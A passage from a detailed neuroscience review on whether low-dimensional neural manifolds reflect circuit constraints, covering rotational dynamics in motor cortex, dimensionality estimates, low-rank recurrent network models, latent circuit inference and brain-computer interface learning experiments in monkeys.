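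But feedback cannot explain everything in motor cortex. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that complex activity begins there 100 to 150 ms before the arm moves, when there is no movement to feed back. They conclude that the rotations may come from connections within motor cortex, from its inputs, or from both. Activity that rotates because of feedback can also still affect movement. In the networks without recurrent connections, the rotating layer controlled the muscles. These results count against one version of the confinement claim, the inference that motor cortex generates the rotations found there, but they do not show whether later stages use those rotations.

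Recording from the cortex does not always produce rotations, either. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) compared two areas that are both active during reaching and found rotations in motor cortex but not in the supplementary motor area. Any explanation of the rotations as a by-product has to account for this difference.

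### Testing against surrogate data

In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a general test of whether structure of this kind goes beyond simpler features of population activity. Neurons tend to have smooth activity, respond similarly in similar conditions, and share patterns with one another. Researchers generate surrogate data sets that have the same covariances across time, neurons and conditions as the real data but are otherwise as random as possible, then run the same analysis on them. If the surrogates rotate as strongly as the recordings, these simpler features are enough to explain the rotation.

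Kalidindi and colleagues applied this test to their networks. In the task of returning the arm after a push, the rotation rule reached an R² of 0.55 for the network with recurrent connections and a median of 0.27 for its surrogates (p = 0.001). The rotations in the monkeys' motor cortex also exceeded those of their surrogates. These results are good evidence that smoothness alone does not produce the rotations. But an R² means little without a comparison, since the network's surrogates, which had only the simpler features of the data, still reached about half its R².

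But the networks without recurrent connections also passed the test (p = 0.02 for the push and 0.01 for the reach). So did the networks that followed a moving target, whose R² was only 0.13. A consistent firing sequence could also pass, because it links particular neurons to particular moments, and the surrogates do not preserve such links. Surrogate data can thus show that a population has extra structure, but not where that structure comes from or whether anything downstream depends on it.

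### How a simple task limits dimension

The design of an experiment can keep activity low-dimensional regardless of the circuit. If an animal reaches for eight targets and the experimenter computes one average state for each, the eight points fit in a flat space of seven dimensions, even if the recording covers a million neurons. Dividing each reach into moments gives many more points, but neighbouring moments have similar states, so the extra points add few dimensions.

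Peiran Gao and colleagues (2017) turned this reasoning into an upper bound on dimensionality, which they called neuronal task complexity. Roughly, they divide the full range of each task variable by the range over which the population's activity stays similar, then multiply the results. If a reach lasts 600 ms and activity stays similar for about 200 ms, time contributes a factor of about 3. If the targets cover 360° and activity stays similar across about 90°, direction contributes a factor of about 4. The bound is then about 12 dimensions, however many neurons the experimenter records.

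The bound applies to the participation ratio, a linear measure of dimensionality equal to the square of the sum of the PCA eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the three-neuron ring, whose eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, it equals 2. In the reaching example, the task and the smoothness of the activity limit the ratio to about 12, so researchers would learn little about the circuit from a measured value of 10. A value of 3 would be more interesting, because something else would have to be lowering the ratio. That could still be a shared input, as with the hundred neurons, rather than the circuit's own connections.

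### Recordings with many dimensions

If simple tasks produce low-dimensional activity, richer conditions should produce activity with more dimensions, and they do. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex. They showed each image twice and counted only the patterns of activity that recurred, so that random variation between trials would not inflate the count. The responses had on the order of 1,000 linear dimensions. Jason Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex and found that the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, without reaching a limit.

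Both groups used linear methods, which estimate the embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension could be far lower, as it is for the twisted ring of head-direction cells. For example, if a hundred neurons fire one after another as an animal's head goes through a full circle, each over its own narrow range of directions, the intrinsic dimension is one. But PCA needs 99 components to describe their activity, because each neuron fires at a different time. So finding 1,000 linear dimensions does not by itself rule out a curved surface with only a few.

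*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on Stringer's recordings. Their method estimates dimension by counting the pairs of data points within a given distance of each other and measuring how fast that count grows with distance. It does this within small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat, and discards neighbourhoods that are still too curved. On a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the method gave a dimension of 2.04, whereas the same calculation on the whole sheet gave 2.73.

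The two 2,800-image recordings from one mouse had estimated intrinsic dimensions of 215 and 189, and the method detected no significant curvature. The participation ratio was about 140. The visual responses therefore seem high-dimensional in both senses, and the example of the hundred neurons does not describe them. The estimates are imprecise, with ranges from about 110 to 245. A surface that folds more finely than the spacing between the recorded points could also look flat and high-dimensional, and 2,800 images are a sparse sample of such a large space.

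With only 32 images, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell to about 20. With 32 gratings that differed only in direction, it was about 12. Direction is a single variable, so the second estimate probably includes variation between trials or an effect of using so few stimuli. Still, the large drop in estimated dimension between 2,800 images and 32 suggests that measured dimension depends heavily on the choice of stimuli. Calling "the brain" or even one area low-dimensional makes little sense without describing the conditions.

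### Networks trained on simple tasks

Fadanni and colleagues also examined recurrent networks, in which they could control the task completely. They trained ten networks on each of 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus, or remembering one stimulus and comparing it with another. Each network had 256 recurrent units and no constraint on the structure of its connections.

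In the simplest task, the network had to respond at once in the direction of the stimulus. Its activity formed a cone. The state began at the tip, where all units were silent, and moved outwards to a ring, on which its position depended on the direction of the response. Two coordinates, time and angle, describe such a surface, and the estimated intrinsic dimension was 2.35. The cone also bent through many directions of the state space, so a linear method counted seven dimensions. (The method, parallel analysis, keeps the principal components whose variance is larger than shuffled data would produce.)

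Across the 20 tasks, most estimates of intrinsic dimension fell between 2 and 4. They were higher when the network had to remember one stimulus while it waited for another. The linear estimates were higher for most tasks, up to 15, and often differed between networks trained on the same task. This supports using intrinsic dimension to compare systems, because it reflected the variables in the task more than accidents of training.

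It also means that a low intrinsic dimension is unsurprising. A network that responds in the right direction at the right time has to carry information about an angle and the stage of the trial. If it carries little else, its activity will have about two intrinsic dimensions, whether its output depends on the whole surface or on a few units, as the muscle depended on neuron 1.

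## What network models show about wiring and manifolds

In a model network, researchers know every connection and can set the activity of every unit, so they can derive the manifold from the wiring. Much of this work uses low-rank connectivity, in which a few activity patterns determine all the connection weights. In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) showed how to predict a network's dynamics from the geometry of those patterns. They note that several older methods for building networks also produce low-rank weights. In Hopfield's model of memory, for example, each stored item adds one pattern to the connections.

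### A network with one pattern of connections

Each unit i in such a network has an input current xi and fires at the rate tanh(xi), which rises with the current and levels off at 1 and −1. (A negative rate means firing below baseline.) If Jij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and nothing outside drives the network, then

τ dxi/dt = −xi + Σj Jij tanh(xj),

where τ is the time a unit's current takes to fall to about 37% of its value when it receives no input.

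In the simplest low-rank network, the weights have rank one: Jij = mi nj / N, where N is the number of units and m and n are two lists with one number per unit. The equation becomes

τ dxi/dt = −xi + mi × (1/N) Σj nj tanh(xj).

The sum on the right is the same number for every unit. The recurrent input is therefore always a multiple of m, whatever the units are doing. Any part of the activity at right angles to m receives no recurrent input, so it decays with time constant τ and is down to 5% after 3τ. The remaining activity lies on the line x = κm, where κ is the position on the line, and it obeys

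τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σi ni tanh(κmi).

One equation now replaces the N equations for the individual units. Suppose every mi is 1 or −1 and ni = 2mi. Each unit then contributes 2 tanh κ to the sum, and the equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. The activity stops changing where κ = 2 tanh κ, which happens at 0 and at about ±1.915. The state at 0 is unstable because 2 tanh κ is about 2κ near 0, which makes the right-hand side about κ, so small deviations grow. The other two states are stable. For instance, a push from 1.915 to 2.2 makes the right-hand side about −0.25, so κ falls back. The network can therefore store one bit in the sign of κ.

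With ni = 0.5mi instead, the only resting state is 0 and all activity dies out. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's general condition for two stable states is that the overlap of the two patterns, (1/N) Σ mi ni, is greater than 1, provided that any additional random connections are weak. The overlap in the earlier example is 2.

The confinement claim, that the circuit itself keeps activity on the manifold, is true of this network. Its connections create the line and return activity to it after a disturbance.

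### Where activity lies and what the connections read

The pattern m determines where the activity lies, and n determines how much each unit's firing contributes to the recurrent input. They can differ, as in the table, where two four-unit networks have the same m but different n.

| Unit | m | n in network A | n in network B | Current before the push | Current after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
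| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1.915 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.915 | −4.415 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1.915 | 4.415 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 1.915 | −0.585 |

On the line, both networks obey τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ, so they have the same manifold, stable states and movement between those states. No one could distinguish the networks from recordings of activity on the line.

Suppose both networks are in the negative state and an experimenter adds (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5) to the four currents. This push is at right angles to m, so κ is still −1.915 immediately afterwards. In network A, the sum that drives κ is about −0.47, so κ rises to roughly −1.3 while the push decays, then returns to −1.915. In network B, the sum is about 1.05, and κ crosses zero and settles at 1.915. The push was entirely off the manifold and soon decayed, but it reversed the state that network B had stored.

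The networks respond differently because n is a multiple of m in network A, but in network B it also has a component off the manifold, in the direction of the push. (The push moves κ for a while even in network A, because tanh levels off, but a very small push would have almost no effect there.) PCA would find m in both networks but would not reveal n's component off the manifold. As in the example of the hundred neurons and the muscle, the variance along a direction doesn't show how much effect activity in that direction has, but here the effect is on the circuit itself, through its own connections.

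For network B, then, κ predicts what happens next only while the activity stays on the line. In the language of causal abstraction, κ is a valid summary for one set of interventions and not for a larger one. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, use a coordinate that avoids this problem. They write the equation for the firing rates r instead of the currents,

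τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(Jr),

and measure the network's position along n, as κ = (1/N) Σ ni ri. The change in this κ depends only on κ itself, wherever the rates happen to be, so the one-number summary stays correct after every push. Both choices give the same equation for κ. A low-dimensional description can therefore be causally complete, but its coordinates have to follow what the connections read.

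Firing rates can follow a curve even when the wiring is low-rank. If m is 1 for one unit and 2 for another, the second fires about twice as fast as the first at κ = 0.1 but only 4% faster at κ = 2, because both are then near their maximum rates. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its embedding dimension can grow with the variety of weights. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, by Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, presents a solvable network in which a few underlying variables produce high-dimensional activity. A recording with many linear dimensions can therefore come from a low-rank circuit.

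### Inputs, more patterns and classes of cells

An external input adds its own dimension to a network's activity. When Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic gave a simulated network of 3,500 units a steady input pattern I, the average activity moved in the plane containing m and I, and PCA recovered this plane. The dimension along I would exist even if the network had only random connections. Part of a manifold can therefore come from the wiring and part from the input, in proportions that depend on the task.

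They used this to design a network that responds to one stimulus, "Go", and ignores another. They set n equal to the input pattern for Go and m equal to the weights of an output unit. The Go stimulus then moves activity along m and produces an output, while the other stimulus moves activity only along its own input pattern. Physiologists could test the prediction that neurons with large weights on the main principal components during Go trials should have stronger connections with one another than average, while neurons with large weights during the other trials should not. The effect may be weak in a real brain, because the task requires only a little structure in the connections and random connections could hide it.

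With r patterns in the connections, the average activity has up to r + 1 dimensions, including one for the input. Such networks can have oscillations or continuous attractors as well as separate stable states. Random connections spread activity into all the other directions and, if they are strong, make it chaotic. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, also obtained the manifold directly from the connectivity in three kinds of network whose units emit discrete spikes, so none of this depends on smooth firing rates.

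Low-dimensional dynamics alone do not always explain how a network performs a task. In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) studied when a network also needs distinct classes of cells. They trained low-rank networks, then built new ones by randomly sampling each unit's weights from a distribution fitted to the trained weights. With a single bell-shaped distribution, the new networks could still make simple perceptual decisions, but they failed at tasks in which the correct response to a stimulus depended on context. Those tasks required several classes of units, each with its own distribution. A contextual cue pushes one class towards the flat part of its response curve, which reduces that class's contribution to the dynamics.

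A network doesn't always need classes of neurons to handle context. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built a rank-two network from random patterns that switches which stimulus it treats as Go when the context changes, because each contextual cue raises the threshold for the stimulus it makes irrelevant. Still, the networks of Dubreuil and colleagues are a problem for the view that the identity of individual neurons never matters once the manifold is known, because two units could contribute similarly to a trajectory and yet belong to classes that a cue affects in opposite ways.

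### Inferring a circuit from activity

Langdon and colleagues objected that a manifold without a circuit is only descriptive. Two of them have since developed a method that estimates both from the same recordings. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, model the activity y of many neurons with a circuit of a few nodes, whose activity is x:

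y = Qx,
dx/dt = −x + f(wrec x + win u),
z = wout x.

Here u is the input from the task, z is the behavioural response, and f replaces negative values with zero. Each column of Q is one node's pattern of activity across the neurons. The matrix wrec contains the connections between nodes. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and the connections until the small circuit reproduces both the neurons' activity and the behaviour.

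They tried the method on an artificial network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, trained on a context-dependent decision task. On each trial, a cue indicates whether colour or motion matters, and then a red or green stimulus appears, moving left or right. If colour matters, the correct response is "right" for red and "left" for green. If motion matters, the correct response is the direction of motion. On a motion trial with green dots moving right, for example, the network has to ignore the colour and respond "right".

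The small circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice. It explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on trials that Langdon and Engel left out of the fit. Each context node inhibits the nodes for the feature that is irrelevant in that context, so on motion trials the colour hardly affects the choice.

A good fit doesn't prove that the trained network works this way, so Langdon and Engel checked the fit against the network's connections, which the fitting procedure had not used. If the fit is right, QᵀWQ should approximately equal wrec, where W is the full 50-by-50 matrix of connections. The correlation between the two was 0.89.

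They then altered the link from node j to node i by adding a multiple of qi qjᵀ to W, where qi and qj are columns of Q. This changes many connections slightly, in a pattern that the small circuit specifies. Weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes should make colour interfere with decisions about motion, and in the trained network it did. Weakening the link from red to the right-hand choice made the network choose right less often on colour trials, also as predicted.

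Langdon and Engel found that a direction in their network's activity carried information about the stimulus but had little effect on the network's choices. They trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of unit activities, to report the motion of the stimulus. Motion was as clearly present along the decoder's axis on colour trials as on motion trials, which seemed to show that the network does not suppress the irrelevant feature. But pushing the activity along this axis hardly changed the network's choices, while a push of the same size along the motion axis of the latent circuit shifted them towards "right".

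These perturbations support the claim about position for this network, because moving the activity along particular directions of the manifold had the effects that the small circuit predicted. They do not test pushes off the manifold, and the fitted connections would not show what those pushes do. For the four-unit networks A and B, with Q as m scaled to length 1, QᵀJQ is 2 for both networks, but the same push reverses only one of them.

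Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task (727 neurons from one and 574 from the other), and again found suppression of the irrelevant feature. Earlier analyses of the same recordings, which looked for directions that correlate with each feature, had found little suppression. When Langdon and Engel set all the connections between nodes to zero and refitted the model, suppression was weaker, so the conclusion depends partly on assuming that the variables interact. Suppression was also weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that it matters for behaviour.

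The evidence from the monkeys is weaker than the evidence from the trained network, because nobody perturbed the cortex along the inferred directions and those directions accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance.

### Different circuits with the same manifold

Networks trained on the same task can develop different circuits. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks on the decision task from different random starting weights, and all performed about equally well. The inferred circuits fell into three groups. In one, the connections were roughly symmetric between left and right. In the other two, stronger inhibition of some sensory nodes was offset by those nodes exciting themselves more. All three groups used suppression, so the networks shared a general mechanism but implemented it differently.

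Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, use models with spiking neurons to address the problem more generally. They find that circuits with quite different structures can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics, but that the structure still limits both the dynamics and the responses of single neurons, so recordings can exclude some circuits.

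A ring of stable states illustrates both findings. Suppose a network's connections are built from two patterns, so that each unit has a pair of weights that can be plotted as a point in a plane. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, each unit has a preferred direction and all units are equally strongly tuned, as in the three-neuron ring. If the weights are random and the points form a round cloud, some units are strongly tuned and others hardly at all. With enough units and strong enough connections, both arrangements produce a ring of stable states, because the points are distributed equally in all directions.

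Four groups of units do not produce a ring of stable states. If their weight pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and n is four times as large as m for each pattern, the two coordinates obey separate copies of the equation τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ. Each coordinate settles at 1.915 or −1.915, which gives four stable states at the corners of a square. If experimenters found that activity could rest anywhere on a ring, they could rule out this circuit, but not the ones whose weight pairs form a circle or a cloud. They could distinguish those two by checking how much tuning strength varies across neurons.

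Pezon (2024), in an earlier conference abstract with the same title, explains that in general the space in which one arranges neurons by their responses need not match the manifold and can have a different number of dimensions. In the example, the neurons fill a circle in one circuit and a plane in the other, while the stable states form a ring in both. The symmetries of the connections link the two spaces. Pezon also describes a way to recover circuit structure from similarities between the activity of different neurons, but tested it only on artificial data.

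Networks A and B show that circuits with identical manifolds can respond differently to the same perturbation. If such circuits responded alike, that would support the claim that position on the manifold determines behaviour.

### Errors from unrecorded neurons

Langdon and Engel had access to all 50 units when they validated their method, but physiologists usually record only a small fraction of a circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this limitation by fitting models to simulated networks whose workings they already knew.

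The first two networks that Qian and colleagues studied both added up an input signal over time and retained the total. One was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none sustains itself, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to pass along the chain. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five underlying variables.

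Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line attractor. Earlier researchers had taken a ratio above 2 between the slowest time constant and the next slowest as a sign of an approximate line attractor, and both models had ratios above 64. The line attractor was entirely wrong for the feedforward chain, since none of the chain's activity patterns decays more slowly than a single neuron's activity does.

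Two neurons are enough to reproduce the error. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 4, both receive independent noise, and neither excites itself. An experimenter records only neuron 2 and fits a model in which that neuron can excite itself. The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for long recordings then gives a self-excitation of 4² / (2 + 4²), or about 0.89. This implies a time constant of 9τ, although each neuron's own time constant is τ. Neuron 2 stays active because neuron 1 continues to drive it, but in the fitted model this persistence comes from self-excitation.

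The error does not arise in every network. When the simulated connections were symmetric, the models recovered real attractors and produced no false ones. But when only part of a nonlinear low-rank network was recorded, the models could have extra stable states or oscillations that the network itself lacked. Knowing that a circuit is low-rank therefore would not rule out the error, even though the link between wiring and manifold is best understood for low-rank networks. The models differ from the latent circuit, but the recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex are also a small sample, so a similar mistake is possible there.

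Recording more neurons improves estimates of a network's dynamics, but slowly. In a simplified network with two stable states, Dinc and colleagues found that the error grows in proportion to the time constant of the underlying variable and shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons recorded, as long as they are a small fraction of the network. A process ten times slower would therefore require a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. Memory and decisions can take seconds, whereas single neurons respond within milliseconds, so the processes that most interest researchers may be among the hardest to reconstruct.

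Qian and colleagues conclude that the main way to confirm a proposed attractor is to perturb activity directly. Knowing part of the wiring can also prevent mistakes. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports that, in a simulated zebrafish circuit, an unconstrained model relied on recurrent connections that did not exist. Another model in the study was limited to the real connections between two populations but not given their strengths, and it recovered the signs and relative sizes of those connections.

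## Learning experiments with brain-computer interfaces

In an ordinary reaching experiment, nobody knows exactly how activity in motor cortex becomes movement. A brain-computer interface replaces the route through the spinal cord and muscles with a formula. Electrodes record some neurons, a program called a decoder turns their activity into the motion of a cursor on a screen, and the animal earns a reward for steering the cursor to a target. As *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out, the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, and the decoder completely defines how their activity moves the cursor. The experimenter chooses the readout direction, which the recordings could not reveal in the example of the hundred neurons and the muscle, and can change it from one trial to the next.

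The experimenter can therefore require particular patterns of activity. If the cursor moves right only when neuron 1 fires fast and neuron 2 fires slowly, the animal has to produce that combination to earn its reward. If the circuit confines activity to a manifold, animals should find combinations off the manifold harder to learn than combinations on it.

### Maps inside and outside the manifold

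Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested this in two rhesus macaques, each with a 96-electrode array in the arm region of primary motor cortex. They used 85–91 electrodes each day and treated the spikes on each electrode as one unit. The monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets around it.

At the start of each day, they estimated the manifold by factor analysis, which models the activity as

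u = Λz + noise,

where u is the list of normalised spike counts in a 45 ms window, z is a list of ten factors, and each column of Λ contains one factor's weights on all the units. The noise is independent for each unit. Factor analysis thus separates fluctuations that units share from those private to a single unit, whereas PCA counts both as variance. The manifold is the set of all weighted sums of the columns of Λ, a flat space with an embedding dimension of ten. The best-fitting number of factors ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8.

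The decoder first estimated the ten factors from the units, then computed the cursor's velocity from the factors and the previous velocity. Sadtler and colleagues shuffled the factors between these two steps to make a within-manifold change, and shuffled the units before the first step to make an outside-manifold change.

An example with four units shows why these changes require different adjustments. Suppose units 1 and 2 always fire together, and so do units 3 and 4. The original map moves the cursor right by the average of units 1 and 2, and up by the average of units 3 and 4. The within-manifold change swaps "right" and "up", and the outside-manifold change swaps units 2 and 3.

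| Activity of units 1–4 | Original map (right, up) | Within-manifold change | Outside-manifold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

After the within-manifold change, the animal can still move the cursor straight right with the pattern that used to move it up. After the outside-manifold change, every natural pattern moves the cursor along the diagonal, and only a pattern that separates the paired units, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), moves it straight right. The maps in the experiment were less extreme, because Sadtler and colleagues chose ones that looked neither too easy nor too hard to learn.

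One monkey then had 600 trials to learn the new map and the other had 400. Sadtler and colleagues measured learning as the share of lost performance the animal regained, combining its success rate with the time it took to reach the target. The monkeys regained proficient control in the 42 within-manifold sessions analysed, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 outside-manifold sessions. The difference was significant in each animal (p < 10⁻⁶ and p < 10⁻³). When the original map returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after within-manifold sessions but not after outside-manifold ones, which also suggests that they had learned little of the outside-manifold maps.

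The outside-manifold maps might have been harder to learn for some other reason, so Sadtler and colleagues checked that both kinds of map impaired performance equally at first, lay at similar angles to the original map, and required similar changes in each unit's preferred direction. For one monkey, the outside-manifold changes shuffled 39 units on average, which gave the animal more dimensions to search than the manifold's ten. For the other monkey, the researchers shuffled units in groups so that both kinds of change had the same number of possible maps, and the difference in learning remained.

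They conclude that low-dimensional descriptions can reveal "causal constraints on the activity attainable by networks of neurons". This evidence is stronger than a recording alone, because they estimated the manifold before changing the map and used it to predict what the animals would learn. But a few hundred trials can show only that patterns off the manifold are hard to produce quickly, and the experiment couldn't test whether curvature matters because it modeled the manifold as a flat ten-dimensional space.

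### Old patterns in new roles

Monkeys could learn a within-manifold map by producing new activity patterns on the manifold or by reusing old ones. To find out which they did, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed 48 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys. In one session, the animal reached every target with the original map, in 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the map changed, it succeeded on 18% of trials and took 3.73 seconds when it did. During its best stretch with the new map, it again reached every target but took 1.88 seconds.

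Golub and colleagues compared three ways in which the activity could have changed:

- In realignment, the animal produces new patterns that drive the cursor as fast as possible under the new map.
- In rescaling, activity varies more along dimensions whose effect on the cursor the new map has weakened, and less along those it has strengthened.
- In reassociation, the animal keeps its old set of patterns but uses them for different movements, as when the pattern for "up" in the four-unit example comes to mean "right".

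For each strategy, the researchers computed the neural activity that would give the best performance with realistic noise and firing rates. They then measured how far each pattern after learning lay from the nearest patterns before learning. These distances did not differ significantly from those reassociation predicted (p = 0.55) and were much smaller than the other two strategies predicted (p < 10⁻¹⁰). The cursor also remained about as slow as reassociation predicted, and substantially slower than realignment predicted.

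Partial realignment was a more plausible explanation. A shift of only about 15% of the way towards full realignment would have accounted for the improvement in behaviour, and such a small change might not show in the overall set of patterns. But the patterns the monkeys used for each movement direction changed far more than partial realignment predicted. Golub and colleagues did find a slight sign of realignment, in that sessions with more improvement also tended to have more variation along the new map's directions.

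If the monkeys could produce only their old patterns, the flat manifold includes patterns they could not produce, just as the plane includes points off the three-neuron ring. Over an hour or two, motor cortex may then be limited to a bounded region within the ten-dimensional manifold found by factor analysis.

This depends on the monkeys having had a reason to improve further. They had room to improve, since they still took longer than with the original map, and Golub and colleagues found no larger changes in the patterns when there was more pressure to change them. But in the example session the animal was already earning a reward on every trial, so moving faster would only have brought the next reward sooner. The set of patterns may look more fixed than it is because the animal settled for a solution that was good enough.

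### New patterns over several days

Sadtler and colleagues suggested that monkeys might learn outside-manifold maps with longer practice. Oby, Golub and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study by training monkeys on such maps day after day (described in Neuroscience News, *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill*). The animals improved, and new patterns of activity appeared. The decoder was the only route from the recorded neurons to the cursor, so the new patterns were a cause of the better control.

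So the manifold that predicted learning on one day was not a permanent boundary. The circuit could still confine activity, since practice can change the circuit, but the manifold describes what the circuit can readily do at a particular time. Someone who measured the manifold only after the long training might include the new patterns and conclude that they had always been available.

Learning can also change neural activity without visibly affecting behaviour. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that after monkeys had learned a new map, they used different activity for the familiar one. This activity stayed suitable for the new map but did not make them worse at the familiar one. The change is possible because a map from ten factors to two velocities leaves eight dimensions along which activity can vary without moving the cursor.

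### Running a sequence backwards

A path can stay on the manifold and still be impossible for the circuit to follow. Under the rotation rule for motor cortex, dx/dt = Mx, the state circles in one direction. Following the same circle in the other direction requires dx/dt = −Mx. If the circuit keeps supplying Mx, some input has to supply −2Mx at every moment, which is twice the circuit's own contribution and opposite in direction. Both directions pass through the same states, so the reversal could be prevented by a limit on how one state leads to the next, but not by a limit on which states are possible.

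With an interface, an experimenter can turn this into a task for the animal. If the cursor displays the state of the population, a path on the screen corresponds to a path in state space, and the experimenter can reward the animal for following it backwards. Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, challenged monkeys to violate the natural time courses of activity in their motor cortex, including by reversing them, and the monkeys could not. According to Carnegie Mellon University, neither visual feedback on how to break the sequence nor the offer of a reward helped.

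This result is better evidence for dynamics in motor cortex than the rotations were. A chain of delayed responses, or PCA applied to smooth data, can produce a rotation on a plot, but neither would explain why an animal can't reverse the order of its activity when it has a reason to. The result also supports part of the claim about position, that where activity lies constrains where it can go next. But the constraint need not come from connections within motor cortex. Feedback through other brain areas could push activity in one direction, just as feedback from the arm produced rotations in networks without recurrent connections.

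In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the experiment, Orsborn (2025) compares the limit to the plateau people reach after hours of practising a tennis serve. She writes that the dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. The experiment is more direct evidence of the constraint than of the computation, because failing to reverse a sequence doesn't show what the brain uses the forward sequence for.

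### Why leaving the manifold is slow

Network models suggest at least two explanations for why the monkeys struggled with outside-manifold maps. Wärnberg and Kumar calculated that the connections in their spiking networks would have to change much more to produce new patterns outside the manifold than new patterns within it. If larger changes take longer to learn, the wiring explains the difference in learning.

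The rank-one network with weights Jij = mi nj / N illustrates the reason. Moving its two stable states to a new line at right angles to m requires replacing the patterns m and n with new ones, m′ and n′. If the new patterns are as long as the old ones and at right angles to them, the total change in the connections, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is √2 times the size of the original connections. If the network only has to reach the positive state after a cue that used to lead to the negative one, the effect of the cue has to change, but the recurrent connections can stay as they are.

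*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) offers a different explanation, based on the signal that guides learning. Feulner and Clopath trained a recurrent network to produce movements, changed its output map, and let its recurrent connections adapt. To improve, each unit needs feedback about how its activity contributed to the error. Given accurate feedback, the network could learn outside-manifold maps as well as within-manifold ones, but when it had to learn the feedback signal too, it succeeded within the manifold and had trouble outside it. The manifold also stayed much the same while the recurrent connections changed, so a stable manifold after learning does not prove that the wiring was stable.

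If outside-manifold learning is slow because it requires a large change in wiring, it would stay slow even with perfect feedback to every neuron, whereas if it is slow because feedback is poor, a better teaching signal should speed it up. The experiments with monkeys do not distinguish the two explanations, because the animals saw only a cursor moving in two dimensions and had to work out how dozens of neurons should change.

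The limit could also lie in the inputs to motor cortex. In the rank-one network, an outside input can push activity off the line without changing any connection. A monkey whose activity stays on the manifold would then lack an input that could push it off, or be unable to learn to use one. Rapid learning within the manifold fits this explanation, since animals often learn a new map in tens or hundreds of trials, which they could do by changing what they aim for rather than by rewiring motor cortex. *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result in people. Activity in a parietal area changed in ways that reflected the person's cognitive strategy, and the area failed to learn when no such strategy could compensate for the new map.

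### Whether a limit on learning makes the manifold a mechanism

A sceptic can still call the manifold a summary, because synapses, inputs and a learning rule could produce all these limits on learning. But the manifold claim is that collective states are constrained, as in Perich and Narain's definition, and nobody proposed a surface that restrains neurons in addition to their connections. Steven Chase, who worked on the monkey experiments, told Nautilus in *Brains cling to old habits when learning new tricks* that the group regards the manifold as "something really intrinsic to the brain".

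The reply is convincing if the constraint comes from the wiring or the available inputs, because the population then can't readily enter states off the manifold. It is weaker if the constraint comes from the learning rule, because the circuit might be able to produce those states even if the monkey hasn't found them. The manifold would then still predict what the animal learns, but it would describe the patterns the animal knows how to use rather than those its circuit allows.

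The experiments also don't show whether the brain itself relies on position on the manifold. The experimenters built the decoder to respond to the factors, so its sensitivity to them isn't evidence that the spinal cord or another cortical area responds to them. And because the animal had to generate all the activity itself, the experiments can't distinguish a state that the circuit can't enter from one that the animal can't find. Stimulating the neurons directly can distinguish them, because the experimenter can put the population into an unfamiliar state without the animal having to learn how.

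## Disrupting activity in motor and premotor cortex

Experimenters can force a population of neurons into a state it does not normally occupy in two main ways. In optogenetics, they give neurons a light-sensitive protein and excite or silence them with a laser. In intracortical microstimulation, they pass small pulses of current through an electrode in the cortex.

### What each view predicts

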